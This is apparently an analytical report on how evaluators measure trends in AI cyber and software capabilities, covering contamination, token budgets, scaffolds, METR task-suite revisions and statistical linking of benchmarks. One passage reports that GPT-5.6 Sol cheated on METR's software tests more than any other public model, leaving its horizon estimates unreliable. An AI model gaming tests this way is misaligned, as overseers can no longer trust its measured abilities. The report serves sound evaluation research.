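Irregular keeps its scenarios entirely private. According to *CyScenarioBench*, it studies real incidents and then builds new environments without using published challenges. Irregular still lists contamination as a risk of its most complete simulations. Even a private test can reach a developer when an evaluator uses a model hosted by that developer, because the tasks pass through the developer's servers. Akhtar and colleagues found that privacy made no detectable difference to saturation, but their finding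 did not concern leaks.

### Reserve tasks and live competitions

A reserve is a set of tasks that the evaluator keeps private to compare with exposed ones. Suppose earlier models scored 50% on both sets, and a new model scores 75% on the exposed tasks and 60% on the reserve. The 15-point gap would suggest exposure, but with 35 independent tasks in each set, its standard error would be about 11 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Evaluators should assign tasks to the two sets at random within each type. If METR had split a larger set of optimisation tasks this way, it would have had private ones to compare with RE-Bench.

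Keeping an end-to-end scenario in reserve requires building at least one more complete network. Scores on the old and reserve networks might still differ because of their designs, rather than because the old one was described in public. Running earlier models on both would help, but only if those models get far enough to produce useful scores.

Lee and colleagues propose using live competitions, whose tasks are new and have no published solutions. Their software lets several agents compete through one team account while hiding each agent's successes from the others. Competitions work well for comparing developers, since all their models can attempt the same new tasks at the same time, but less well for measuring change, because next year's model will face different tasks. Competitions also end before evaluators can make many attempts, and Lee and colleagues could not make enough to calculate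 reliable confidence intervals.

### Do generated variants keep difficulty constant?

Another remedy is to generate new versions of an old task automatically. In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) made 23 variants of each of 16 Python tasks from two public batteries by renaming parts of the program, inserting redundant code or comments, or making the code deliberately hard to read. They checked that the original way of solving the task still worked. They tested nine models in 13 configurations, with five runs of each task version.

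| Change to the program | Average success |
|---|---|
| New names and added comments | 96.1% |
| Redundant loops | 88.5% |
| New names and redundant loops | 81.2% |
| New names, comments and three kinds of redundant code | 55.7% |
| Obfuscation tool alone | 28.4% |

Variants of a task can differ greatly in difficulty even when the underlying weakness is the same. If an evaluator tested one model on the original tasks and a newer model on obfuscated ones, the newer model could look much worse without being any less capable.

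The mildest changes to a task seem to make little difference to its difficulty, but Honarvar and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that leading models could already solve, so a small increase in difficulty would hardly show. Mild changes may also provide little protection. Changing names can stop a model from reusing a memorised flag or finding the task by searching for its exact text, but the model can still apply a solution method it remembers. Changing the solution would protect the task better, but would create a different task that might be easier or harder.

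Evaluators can check whether a variant is as hard as the original by testing both on models that finished training before the original became public and have no internet access. If those models do equally well on both, but a later model does much better on the original, exposure is a likely reason. This method requires earlier models that can solve some of the tasks, so it may not work for a difficult range. Honarvar and colleagues tested single programs, so their results can't show how changing one machine would affect a 32-step attack on a whole network.

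### Outside scrutiny and reuse

Keeping a test private makes it easier to reuse but harder for outsiders to check for mistakes. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro because their tasks and solutions were available. If a private battery had tests that rejected correct answers, only the evaluator and the people it chose to consult could discover this.

Transcripts are the best evidence that a model completed a range without cheating, but a full transcript of a successful attack also shows how to complete the range. AISI could let other government institutes or independent auditors read its transcripts confidentially, and publish the protocol, the scores and a summary that leaves out the solution. Readers would have to trust those reviewers, but they would no longer depend on AISI's word alone.

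An evaluator can publish a random sample of a battery's tasks and keep the rest in use. Outsiders can then look for faults in the sample and estimate how common they are in the whole battery. Partial publication is harder with a range, because revealing even a few steps may help a model finish the entire attack. It may be better to keep the solution private until the range no longer separates leading models, and then show it to outside experts who can check the old results. Even a retired range may contain attack methods too dangerous to publish in full.

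## How far does a trend depend on token budget and scaffold?

Even if a test stays secret and its tasks never change, the rate of progress it measures can depend on how the test is run. When AISI raised the token budget for its battery from 2.5 million to 50 million, the trend across models from the past year became about 60% steeper. The scaffold made less difference in METR's published comparisons, although it mattered for some models. Nearly all of this evidence comes from batteries, so it is hard to tell whether end-to-end scenarios are more sensitive to these choices.

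### Identical conditions or equal elicitation

"The same test" can mean that every model gets the same prompts, tools and token budget, or that the evaluator works equally hard to bring out each model's best performance. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends always scoring answers in the same way, but choosing how strictly to standardise everything else according to the test's purpose. Its reason is that a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what the model could do with a better one. The guidance formally excludes tests of agents, though the Network thinks many of its recommendations apply to them.

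Suppose an older model, A, scores 40% with a small token budget and 45% with a large one. A newer model, B, scores 50% and 75%. Measured progress is 10 percentage points at the small budget and 30 at the large one. Both figures are correct, and each compares the models under identical conditions. B's odds of success are 1.5 times A's at the small budget and 3.7 times at the large one, so the percentage scale doesn't explain the difference. An evaluator who gave each model the budget at which it scored highest would report 30 points. Comparing A's small-budget score with B's large-budget score would give 35 points, five of which A could have gained from the extra tokens alone.

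Equal elicitation is harder to define than identical conditions. An evaluator could spend a week on each new model, but a week's work in 2026 benefits from techniques that nobody had in 2024, so part of the trend would come from better elicitation. Identical conditions aren't always possible. When METR last re-estimated its time horizons, it left out GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, partly because it would have had to change its scaffold significantly to rerun them.

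Elicitation also uses up tasks, because evaluators who adjust prompts and tools on the same tasks they report may fit the setup to those tasks. As a starting point, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using 70% to 80% of a test's items for tuning and keeping the rest for the final score. On a battery of 71 tasks, that would leave at most 21 to report. Under the assumptions of the earlier calculation, the smallest rise the battery could reliably detect would grow from about 17 percentage points to about 41. This is more than the roughly 31 points expected from scaling by the square root of the number of tasks, because a larger rise also means that the two models differ on more tasks, which makes the result vary more by chance. The evaluator could avoid this loss by tuning on other tasks of the same kind. An evaluator with only one range would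 have to build or borrow another network for tuning.

### What AISI's cap does to its trend

AISI runs its time-horizon series under identical conditions, with a simple scaffold and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. The limit keeps horizons measurable and comparable over time, but both it and the simple scaffold understate what the models can do. AISI describes the limit as relatively low. On its ranges, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and notes that performance would probably keep improving beyond that.

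The token cap affects long tasks most. For 78 of its own tasks and 211 of METR's, AISI compared how long a person takes with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve the task. The number of tokens rose roughly with human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. Under the cap, an agent can make a full attempt at a short task but may run out of tokens partway through a long one. The cap therefore produces some of the failures that AISI needs to fit its curve, and those failures may not reflect a lack of skill.

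A trend measured under a token cap is also partly a trend in efficiency. McFadyen and colleagues' regression on the capture-the-flag tasks implies that, on solved tasks of average difficulty, a model released in April 2026 used about a quarter as many output tokens as one released in April 2025. If total token use fell by the same proportion, and tokens rise in proportion to task length, the newer model could complete tasks four times as long under the same cap, which is two doublings of its horizon, without having learned to solve anything new.

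Despite this advantage for newer models at small budgets, AISI found faster growth at larger ones. The estimated horizon at the frontier was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. If the trend in AISI's February estimate were 60% steeper, its doubling time would fall from 4.7 months to 2.9.

The 60% figure is less certain than the direction of the change. The longest task in the battery takes an expert 12 hours, so a horizon of 14 hours is an extrapolation. AISI had previously considered it impossible to calculate horizons without the 2.5-million-token cap. To estimate them at 50 million tokens, it used a penalised fit, a method that discourages extreme curves when the data contain few failures. The estimated growth therefore depends partly on how strong that penalty is and on the few frontier models in the trend.

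### How much the budget matters on different tests

In the main experiment by McFadyen and colleagues, all six models attempted all five benchmarks under every condition. Each model made five attempts at each task with feedback on whether its answers were correct, and five without. When an attempt exceeded the model's context window, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary written by the model. The table shows how much the average score rose between the largest token budget in typical published evaluations and the largest in the study.

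| Benchmark | Typical budget, in tokens | Largest budget tested | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software tasks) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

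These gains are not directly comparable, because the budget rose by less than half on TerminalBench and more than 600-fold on HealthBench. The HealthBench result is the clearest evidence that extra tokens don't always help. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. The budget would hardly affect a trend on HealthBench but might greatly affect one in cyber skills.

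Software tasks may be less sensitive to token budget than cyber tasks. In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), METR raised Claude Opus 4.5's token limit from 8 million to 32 million, and the model's preliminary time horizon barely changed. This result covers only one model in one scaffold, but it fits the small gain on SWE-Bench Pro. AISI also cites METR's results as a reason to doubt that its own findings apply to all software work.

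The study's cyber results come from data AISI had already collected under a similar protocol, with a different selection of models. McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models on the capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at the 50-million-token limit. On "The Last Ones", three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens.

The definition of "still improving" is lenient. A model qualifies if its score rose over the last doubling of the budget at a rate of at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, which is only 0.3 points between 25 million and 50 million tokens. With five attempts at each of 71 tasks, two late successes would be enough. The result shows that none of the ten curves had become flat, but not how much the models still had to gain. AISI provides stronger evidence that large budgets matter. In one of its experiments, models solved about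 8% of the tasks only after it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

A single extra step in any one run on the range would have met the definition, so the two models that did not qualify, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, completed no further steps in any run between 50 million and 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues think Sonnet 4.5 had reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview had levelled off at a high score. Raising the budget further might let Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 partly catch up with Mythos Preview. A larger budget could therefore make the latest progress look smaller on this range, whereas AISI found the opposite on its battery.

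The battery results also help explain why larger budgets reveal faster progress. In the regression by McFadyen and colleagues, a model from April 2026 was about 49 percentage points more likely than one from April 2025 to unlock a capture-the-flag task of average difficulty, and its success rate on the tasks it unlocked was about 22 points higher. Both gains were larger on harder tasks, which tend to need more tokens, so a small budget can hide much of the improvement.

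### Comparing generations over a shared range of budgets

McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing model generations at matched token budgets across a wide shared range, because any single budget gives only one of many possible rates of progress when newer models gain more from extra tokens. On the capture-the-flag tasks, newer models almost always gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens once they had begun to solve tasks. The rank correlation between release date and this gain was 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match. On Humanity's Last Exam, the same correlation was only 0.07, so the choice of budget would matter less for that trend.

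One set of runs at a large token budget can provide scores at every smaller budget, if the evaluator records how many tokens an agent had used when it solved a task. The score at a smaller budget is the share of attempts that had succeeded by that point. Runs at 50 million tokens therefore also provide the score at 2.5 million, but not the other way around. This lets an evaluator continue an old series while starting another at a larger budget.

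AISI reports that an attempt at its 50-million-token limit costs about $10 on average, so five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550. That seems affordable for each new model.

A small-budget score read from a long run may be inaccurate, because an agent that knows its limit may behave differently as it gets close to it. In the runs with developers' coding tools, METR told agents how many tokens they had left, and it was concerned that agents with too few might rush to submit answers at the end. An agent with 50 million tokens has no reason to hurry at 2.4 million, so its score at 2.5 million may be lower than if that were its limit. Evaluators can check this by testing at least one model with both the long budget and the small one.

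Matching token budgets also requires counting tokens the same way for every model. *DecompGym* (2026), a benchmark for agents that design algorithms, reports token use for eleven models but leaves out Gemini 3.8 Flash because its total isn't comparable with the others. Google's tool counts cached tokens, which the model rereads from stored text, but doesn't record whether the input count already includes them.

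### One long attempt or several short ones

McFadyen and colleagues compared one attempt using a full token budget with ten attempts using a tenth of it each, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average success rate was 42% with one attempt and 61% with ten. On all five benchmarks, though, newer models tended to gain less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, the latest Anthropic model and the two latest OpenAI models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

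An evaluator who switched from one long attempt to ten short ones would therefore probably measure slower progress, even if the total budget stayed the same. Letting agents submit several answers in one attempt may have a similar effect, since newer models tended to gain less from this on Humanity's Last Exam and TerminalBench. These patterns are tentative because they come from only six models.

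It may be best to split a token budget into a few sessions. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reports that once an agent has summarised its earlier work a few times, a long session improves results no faster than repeated independent attempts. On a shape-packing puzzle with a total budget of 100 million tokens, three sessions gave better results than one long session or ten short ones.

A cyber range leaves less freedom to split a token budget across attempts, because each new attempt starts again from the first step. According to AISI, no model has finished "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens. Ten attempts of 10 million tokens each would probably produce no completions, although together they use as many tokens as one attempt of 100 million.

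### METR's change of platform

METR has measured how changing the software around a model affects its results on the same tasks. It moved its evaluations from Vivaria, a platform it built in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source framework from AISI. Before relying on the new results, METR tested five models on the old set of tasks using both platforms. The table shows the time horizon at which each model succeeds half the time.

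| Model | Vivaria, in minutes | Inspect, in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

The horizons have wide margins of error, mostly because a different selection of tasks could have given different results. Both platforms used the same tasks, so METR could compare them more sensitively by pairing each model's scores task by task. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher on Vivaria. If the platforms were equivalent, at least two of the five models would differ significantly at the 5% level only about 2% of the time, so both results are unlikely to be due to chance. METR concludes that these two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including its prompts, and that Vivaria's scaffold suited them slightly better.

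The choice of platform has little effect on the trend. From GPT-4o to Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 5.0 times on Vivaria and 5.5 times on Inspect, so measured growth was about 10% faster on Inspect. If METR had tested GPT-4o only on Vivaria and Opus 4.5 only on Inspect, it would have found 4.9 doublings. When METR ran three models on its newer set of tasks, the two platforms gave almost the same horizons, including 116 and 119 minutes for o3, so o3's disadvantage on Inspect may have been specific to the old tasks.

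This comparison covers fairly simple, general-purpose scaffolds, so it can't show how much a more elaborate one might change a trend. METR's tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's own coding tools found no significant advantage either, but preliminary results in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* suggest that different models work better with different scaffolds. Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct, a simple loop in which the agent acts and sees the result. GPT-5 did better in Triframe, which generates several possible actions and rates them before carrying one out. METR's main measurements use the better scaffold for each of these two models, so they are closer to equal elicitation than AISI's fixed setup is.

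### Are long scenarios more exposed?

A range is likely to be more sensitive to the token budget than a battery of short tasks, because long tasks need more tokens. AISI estimates that the range "The Last Ones" would take an expert about 20 hours. No model tested so far would have finished it under the 2.5-million-token cap that keeps the battery's scores away from the ceiling.

A larger budget also changes scores more abruptly on a range than on a battery. A battery's score rises gradually because each increase lets the model complete a few more tasks. No model completed "The Last Ones" below 30 million tokens, but the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint completed it in six of ten attempts with a limit of up to 100 million. Milestone scores reduce this problem because they can distinguish models that run out of tokens at different steps.

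The scaffold could also have a large effect. In a long attack, the agent has to summarise its earlier work many times, and a summary that omits a necessary detail may stop the agent at a later step. Small differences at each step, whether they come from the model or the scaffold, also compound over a long chain.

The data are too limited to confirm that length makes the difference. McFadyen and colleagues tested only five models on a single range, which they left out of their task-by-task analysis. "The Last Ones" differs from the capture-the-flag tasks in length, but also in its chained steps, partial credit, higher token limit and the models AISI tested on it. Any of these could affect how scores respond to the token budget. Results from other fields don't show a simple pattern either. Extra tokens raised scores far more on the self-contained questions in Humanity's Last Exam than on the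 longer software tasks, though the increases in budget were very unequal.

A direct test would need several ranges of different lengths. Evaluators could turn the steps of each range into separate tasks, then run the same old and new models on both versions with several budgets and at least two scaffolds. If measured progress changed more with budget or scaffold on the complete ranges than on the separate steps, chaining would be the likely cause. If it changed most on the longest ranges, length would matter as well. AISI's two original ranges would be too few, because a difference in results could come from any other difference between an office network and an industrial one.

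## Can tasks be replaced without breaking the trend line?

Evaluators who keep the protocol fixed still have to replace tasks, because models master some, solutions to others leak, and some turn out to be faulty. A battery's results can still be compared over time if the new version keeps enough old tasks or is run on enough old models, but the trend may still change. When METR revised its software tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the pace of progress since 2023 rose by about a quarter, although the models were mostly the same. End-to-end scenarios are much harder to link because two of them rarely share any tasks, and a model's complete failure on a new scenario gives almost no information about how that scenario compares with the old one.

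### How educational testing links old and new questions

Exam boards write new questions every year and still have to tell whether pupils have improved. A raw score can't show this, since it depends on both the pupils' ability and the questions' difficulty. Item response theory separates the two by placing them on one scale. A common version is:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

P is the probability of a correct answer, θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates weaker from stronger test-takers. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%.

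Only the difference between ability (θ) and difficulty (b) matters, so the scale has no natural zero. Suppose testers analyse two years separately, setting zero each time at the average test-taker's ability. Twenty anchor questions appear in both years, and their average difficulty is 0 in the first year and −1.2 in the second. If the questions haven't become easier, the second group must be 1.2 units more able, so the testers add 1.2 to every ability and difficulty from the second year. With a = 1, the average second-year test-taker has a 77% chance of answering an average anchor question correctly, up from 50% in the first year, and all the new questions are now on the first year's scale.

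This works only if the anchors keep their difficulty. If some of the answers leaked, the testers would mistake the higher scores for greater ability. They can look for anchors that shifted much more than the rest, but this requires a fair number of anchors. More anchors also make the link more precise. If the shifts of individual anchors have a standard deviation of 0.8, four anchors give a standard error of 0.4, and 25 give 0.16.

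The same pupils could also take both tests, but they would learn in between. An AI model doesn't, so old models are unusually good anchors as long as their developers keep the same versions available.

Anchors can change even if their wording stays the same. The US National Assessment of Educational Progress has tracked pupils' reading since the 1970s, and its 1986 results showed an implausibly large fall since 1984 among 9- and 17-year-olds. Albert Beaton and Rebecca Zwick investigated the fall in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (1990). Many of the questions were the same in both years, but they appeared in different booklets, in a different order and with different time limits. When the testers later gave the old and new booklets to randomly chosen groups of pupils, these changes explained much of the apparent fall. Beaton advised keeping the measure the same when measuring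 change.

AI evaluators can check for such effects by running some models under both sets of conditions, as METR did when it changed platform.

### METR's formula

METR places tasks on a scale by the time people need for them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks in software and research. The formula is:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the probability that an AI model completes a task, and t is the time a skilled person needs for it. METR estimates h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β determines how steeply p falls as tasks get longer.

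To find the horizon for another probability, set p to that value and solve for t:

β(log h − log t) = log(p / (1 − p))

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For an 80% success rate, 1/p − 1 is 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). A model with a 50% horizon of 8 hours has an 80% horizon of 2 hours if β is 1, and about 48 minutes if β is 0.6.

This closely resembles item response theory, with log h as ability and log t as difficulty, except that the steepness belongs to the AI model instead of the task. More importantly, difficulty comes from human times, not from the results of the models taking the test. METR can therefore add a four-hour task without any anchor, because its length places it on the scale. If human time measured difficulty for AI models exactly, replacing tasks would change the horizons only by chance.

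But METR calls human time a very imperfect proxy for difficulty, and it is also hard to measure. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticises the timings for coming from a very small and biased sample of people. A constant bias would shift every horizon without changing the trend, but the trend would also change if new tasks had a different bias from old ones.

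### From 170 tasks to 228

In version 1.1 of its suite, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, raising the total from 170 to 228. Of the updates, 27 changed a task's definition, 13 changed its human time, and 13 changed both. The changes and removals mostly dealt with confusing descriptions, faulty scoring and tasks that were easy to cheat on. If METR kept all 53 updated tasks, 102 tasks carried over unchanged, which is 60% of the old suite and 45% of the new one.

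METR wanted to measure stronger models, so it increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This narrowed the uncertainty. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit of the interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. However, METR had timed humans on only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

The table shows the 50% horizons of seven models, in minutes.

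| Model | Version 1 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The new suite lowered the horizon estimates for the oldest models and raised them for the newer ones, which made the trend steeper. Between the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and GPT-5, the horizon doubled 4.0 times on the old suite and 5.9 times on the new one. For all models since 2023, switching suites cut the estimated doubling time from 165 days to 131, which implies growth of about 6.9-fold a year instead of 4.6-fold.

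The intervals around those doubling times, 129 to 211 days and 107 to 161 days, overlap, but this offers limited reassurance. As METR points out, the intervals show how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas these two suites share many of theirs. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it updated them without rigid selection criteria, so the new trend measures a slightly different quantity.

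Readers can easily mistake such a change for a change in AI progress. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats the faster estimate of progress as the most relevant part of the update for people who follow AI. Some of the acceleration may be real, since the new suite measures strong models better, but some comes from the choice of tasks.

To help separate these explanations, an analyst could fit the trend once to the 102 unchanged tasks and once to the 73 additions, using the same models and runs. If the horizon grew much faster on the additions, the mix of tasks would account for much of the change.

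### Old models that can't take the new test

METR re-estimated horizons for only 14 of the 33 models that had them in version 1. Developers had withdrawn some of the others, some would have needed major changes to the scaffold, and some had been too far behind the frontier at release to affect the trend. METR used its old platform to test the March 2023 GPT-4 and o1-preview on the new tasks just before those models became unavailable.

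For the years before 2023, METR joined the version 1 horizons of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to the new ones. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days. This doesn't show that the two versions agree, because those three models never attempted the new tasks. If their horizons would also have fallen with those tasks included, as GPT-4's did, the joined trend starts too high and is too flat. But the three models would probably have failed most of the new tasks, so the error may be small.

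Evaluators have to run a model on the new tasks before its developer withdraws it. After that, they can rescore its saved answers but can't test it on anything new. Open-weight models are safer anchors because anyone can keep a copy, but they tend to be weaker than the best closed models, so they may score too low on a hard new test to be useful.

Errors also build up over several revisions. If each link between versions has an independent standard error of a quarter of a doubling, five links have a combined standard error of about 0.56 doublings, or roughly two months of progress at one doubling every four months. Evaluators could check the whole chain if some models had taken several versions of the test.

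### A statistical correction and a 16-hour limit

Statistical mistakes are easier to repair than changes in tasks, because evaluators can recalculate every old horizon from saved results. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake in its method. Its fit had included a penalty on β², which made the curves too shallow. This lowered the 50% horizons of weak models and raised those of strong ones, so the trend looked too steep. The correction reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling.

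The mistake mattered most for strong models because the suite contains few tasks they fail. METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as if the model had succeeded in every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the assumed performance was strictly better than the real one. A few failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length.

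Fitting other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and could double their 80% horizons. METR considers task selection an even larger source of uncertainty. Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could have been a statistical artefact.

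METR's *February 2026 progress report* described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its public chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks take that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

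GPT-5.6 Sol then made the problem worse, because METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run in its ReAct scaffold. The model's estimated horizon was 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the attempts that involved cheating. These figures are 4.6 doublings apart, or about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. METR doesn't consider any of the estimates for this model reliable.

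### The revision of November 2026

A METR employee predicted in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that colleagues might struggle to create new software tasks, from a distribution similar to the existing one, that could measure models through the end of 2026. METR has since turned partly to other kinds of task. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on only five such tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly and a dataset of conceptual arguments.

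METR published a larger update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that require judgment. METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, and models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

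Longer tasks raise the ceiling, but their lengths are estimates, and noisy estimates tend to make the longest tasks look longer than they are. Adding open-ended tasks changes what the suite measures. Suppose a model completes 80% of automatically scored four-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks that need judgment. It would average 74% on a suite in which a tenth of the tasks need judgment, and 56% on one in which four-tenths do. The same model would appear to have become worse. Reporting separate trends for the two kinds of task would avoid this.

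### Using models to join benchmarks

Instead of relying on human time, evaluators can link tests through models that have taken several of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a collaboration between Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, use this formula:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Item response theory uses results on individual questions, but these are often unavailable, so Ho and colleagues use each benchmark's overall score.

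Suppose model X scores 50% on an old benchmark and model Y scores 88%. On a newer benchmark, Y scores 12% and model Z scores 50%. If both benchmarks have a slope of 1, Y is 2 units above X, and Z is 2 units above Y. Z is therefore 4 units above X, although X and Z have no benchmark in common.

However, Y alone isn't enough to estimate the new benchmark's slope. If the slope were 2, Z would be only 1 unit above Y and 3 above X. Estimating the slope requires at least two models of known capability whose scores aren't close to 0% or 100%, and checking whether the curve fits requires a third.

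Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because these would have provided little overlap. As with item response theory, the scale has no natural zero or unit, so they set both by giving WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, while the frontier rises by 0.55 units a year. Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it updates as results arrive and reports on a different numerical scale.

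The newest benchmarks are the hardest to place on the linked scale. Most models score near zero on them, where the curve is almost flat, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates these benchmarks' difficulty. Much of the data also comes from outside sources that used different scaffolds for different models, so the protocol problems in the original scores carry over to the linked scale.

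### What one scale leaves out

The Rosetta Stone method treats capability as a single number. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't true, but find that the method predicts scores fairly well on benchmarks with plenty of data. The exceptions follow a pattern, with several Claude models doing better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test of working out where a photograph was taken, while Gemini models tend to do the reverse.

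Specialisation is a more serious problem for dangerous capabilities. Cybench is the only hacking test on the list of benchmarks. If a developer trained a model heavily on hacking, that skill could improve sharply while the model's general score hardly changed. An evaluator could fit the formula to hacking tests alone, but would then need results from many models on several of those tests.

Even if a linked scale ranks models correctly, its units may not be equal. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that claims about the speed of progress need an interval scale, on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement, and that no measure of AI capability provides one. For example, Ho and colleagues found that a model's score C on the Rosetta Stone scale predicts its METR horizon well with the formula exp(3.69 × C − 4.58). A steady gain of 0.55 units a year is therefore linear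 progress on the Rosetta Stone scale but exponential growth in the horizon, of about 7.6-fold a year.

This affects claims about acceleration too. On their own scale, Ho and colleagues found that progress nearly doubled in speed from April 2024. But their detection method raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average in simulated data with no acceleration, so they recommend using it only to flag cases for further study. By November 2026, people were drawing large conclusions from similar measurements. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi describes Anthropic's progress in terms of the ECI and reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* says that Anthropic redacted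 most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusions.

Converting a linked scale into hours also assumes that an hour means the same thing in every set of tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Fitting METR's formula to the geometric midpoints of those ranges gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours, far below the 16 hours or more that METR had already measured for Mythos Preview. The models differ, but most of the gap probably comes from the difference in tasks.

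OpenAI's figures for March, 23% and 13%, give a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. That horizon therefore doubled roughly every five months, which is not far from METR's trend, but the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. These calculations are rough because each curve has only two points, and the 80% horizons lie well outside the data. They do fit Naam's argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extending METR's chart with ECI scores greatly overstates the length of real research tasks that AI can complete, and that OpenAI's 80% horizon has grown much more slowly than forecasts based on such charts implied.

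### Linking two scenarios through old models

If AISI replaced "The Last Ones" with a range built around a different network, the two ranges would have no tasks in common. AISI could link their results by running old models on the new range. Those models would need to still be available, be run under the same protocol on both ranges, and finish some but not all of their attempts on each.

The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview meets the last condition on AISI's two existing ranges. It completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten, so its odds of finishing were 3.5 times as high on "The Last Ones". But with so few attempts, the 95% interval for that ratio runs from about 0.5 to 22, so the results don't establish which range is harder.

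Around 100 attempts at each range would narrow the interval to a factor of 1.8 in either direction. These attempts would cost about $17,000 in total, at AISI's figure of about $85 each. The link between the ranges would still depend on one model, which might be especially good at attacking office networks. Testing several models on both ranges would show whether the difference in difficulty was similar for all of them.

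Weak models don't help much in comparing the difficulty of an old range and a new one. A model that finishes none of ten attempts could have any true completion rate up to about 26%. If it scores zero on both ranges, its results don't show which is harder. If it finishes six of ten on the old range and none on the new one, the new range is harder for it. Its odds of finishing are probably at least four times lower there, but they could just as well be 4,000 times lower. When a later model finishes half its attempts on the new range, the evaluator can tell that it is better than the old model, but not by how much.

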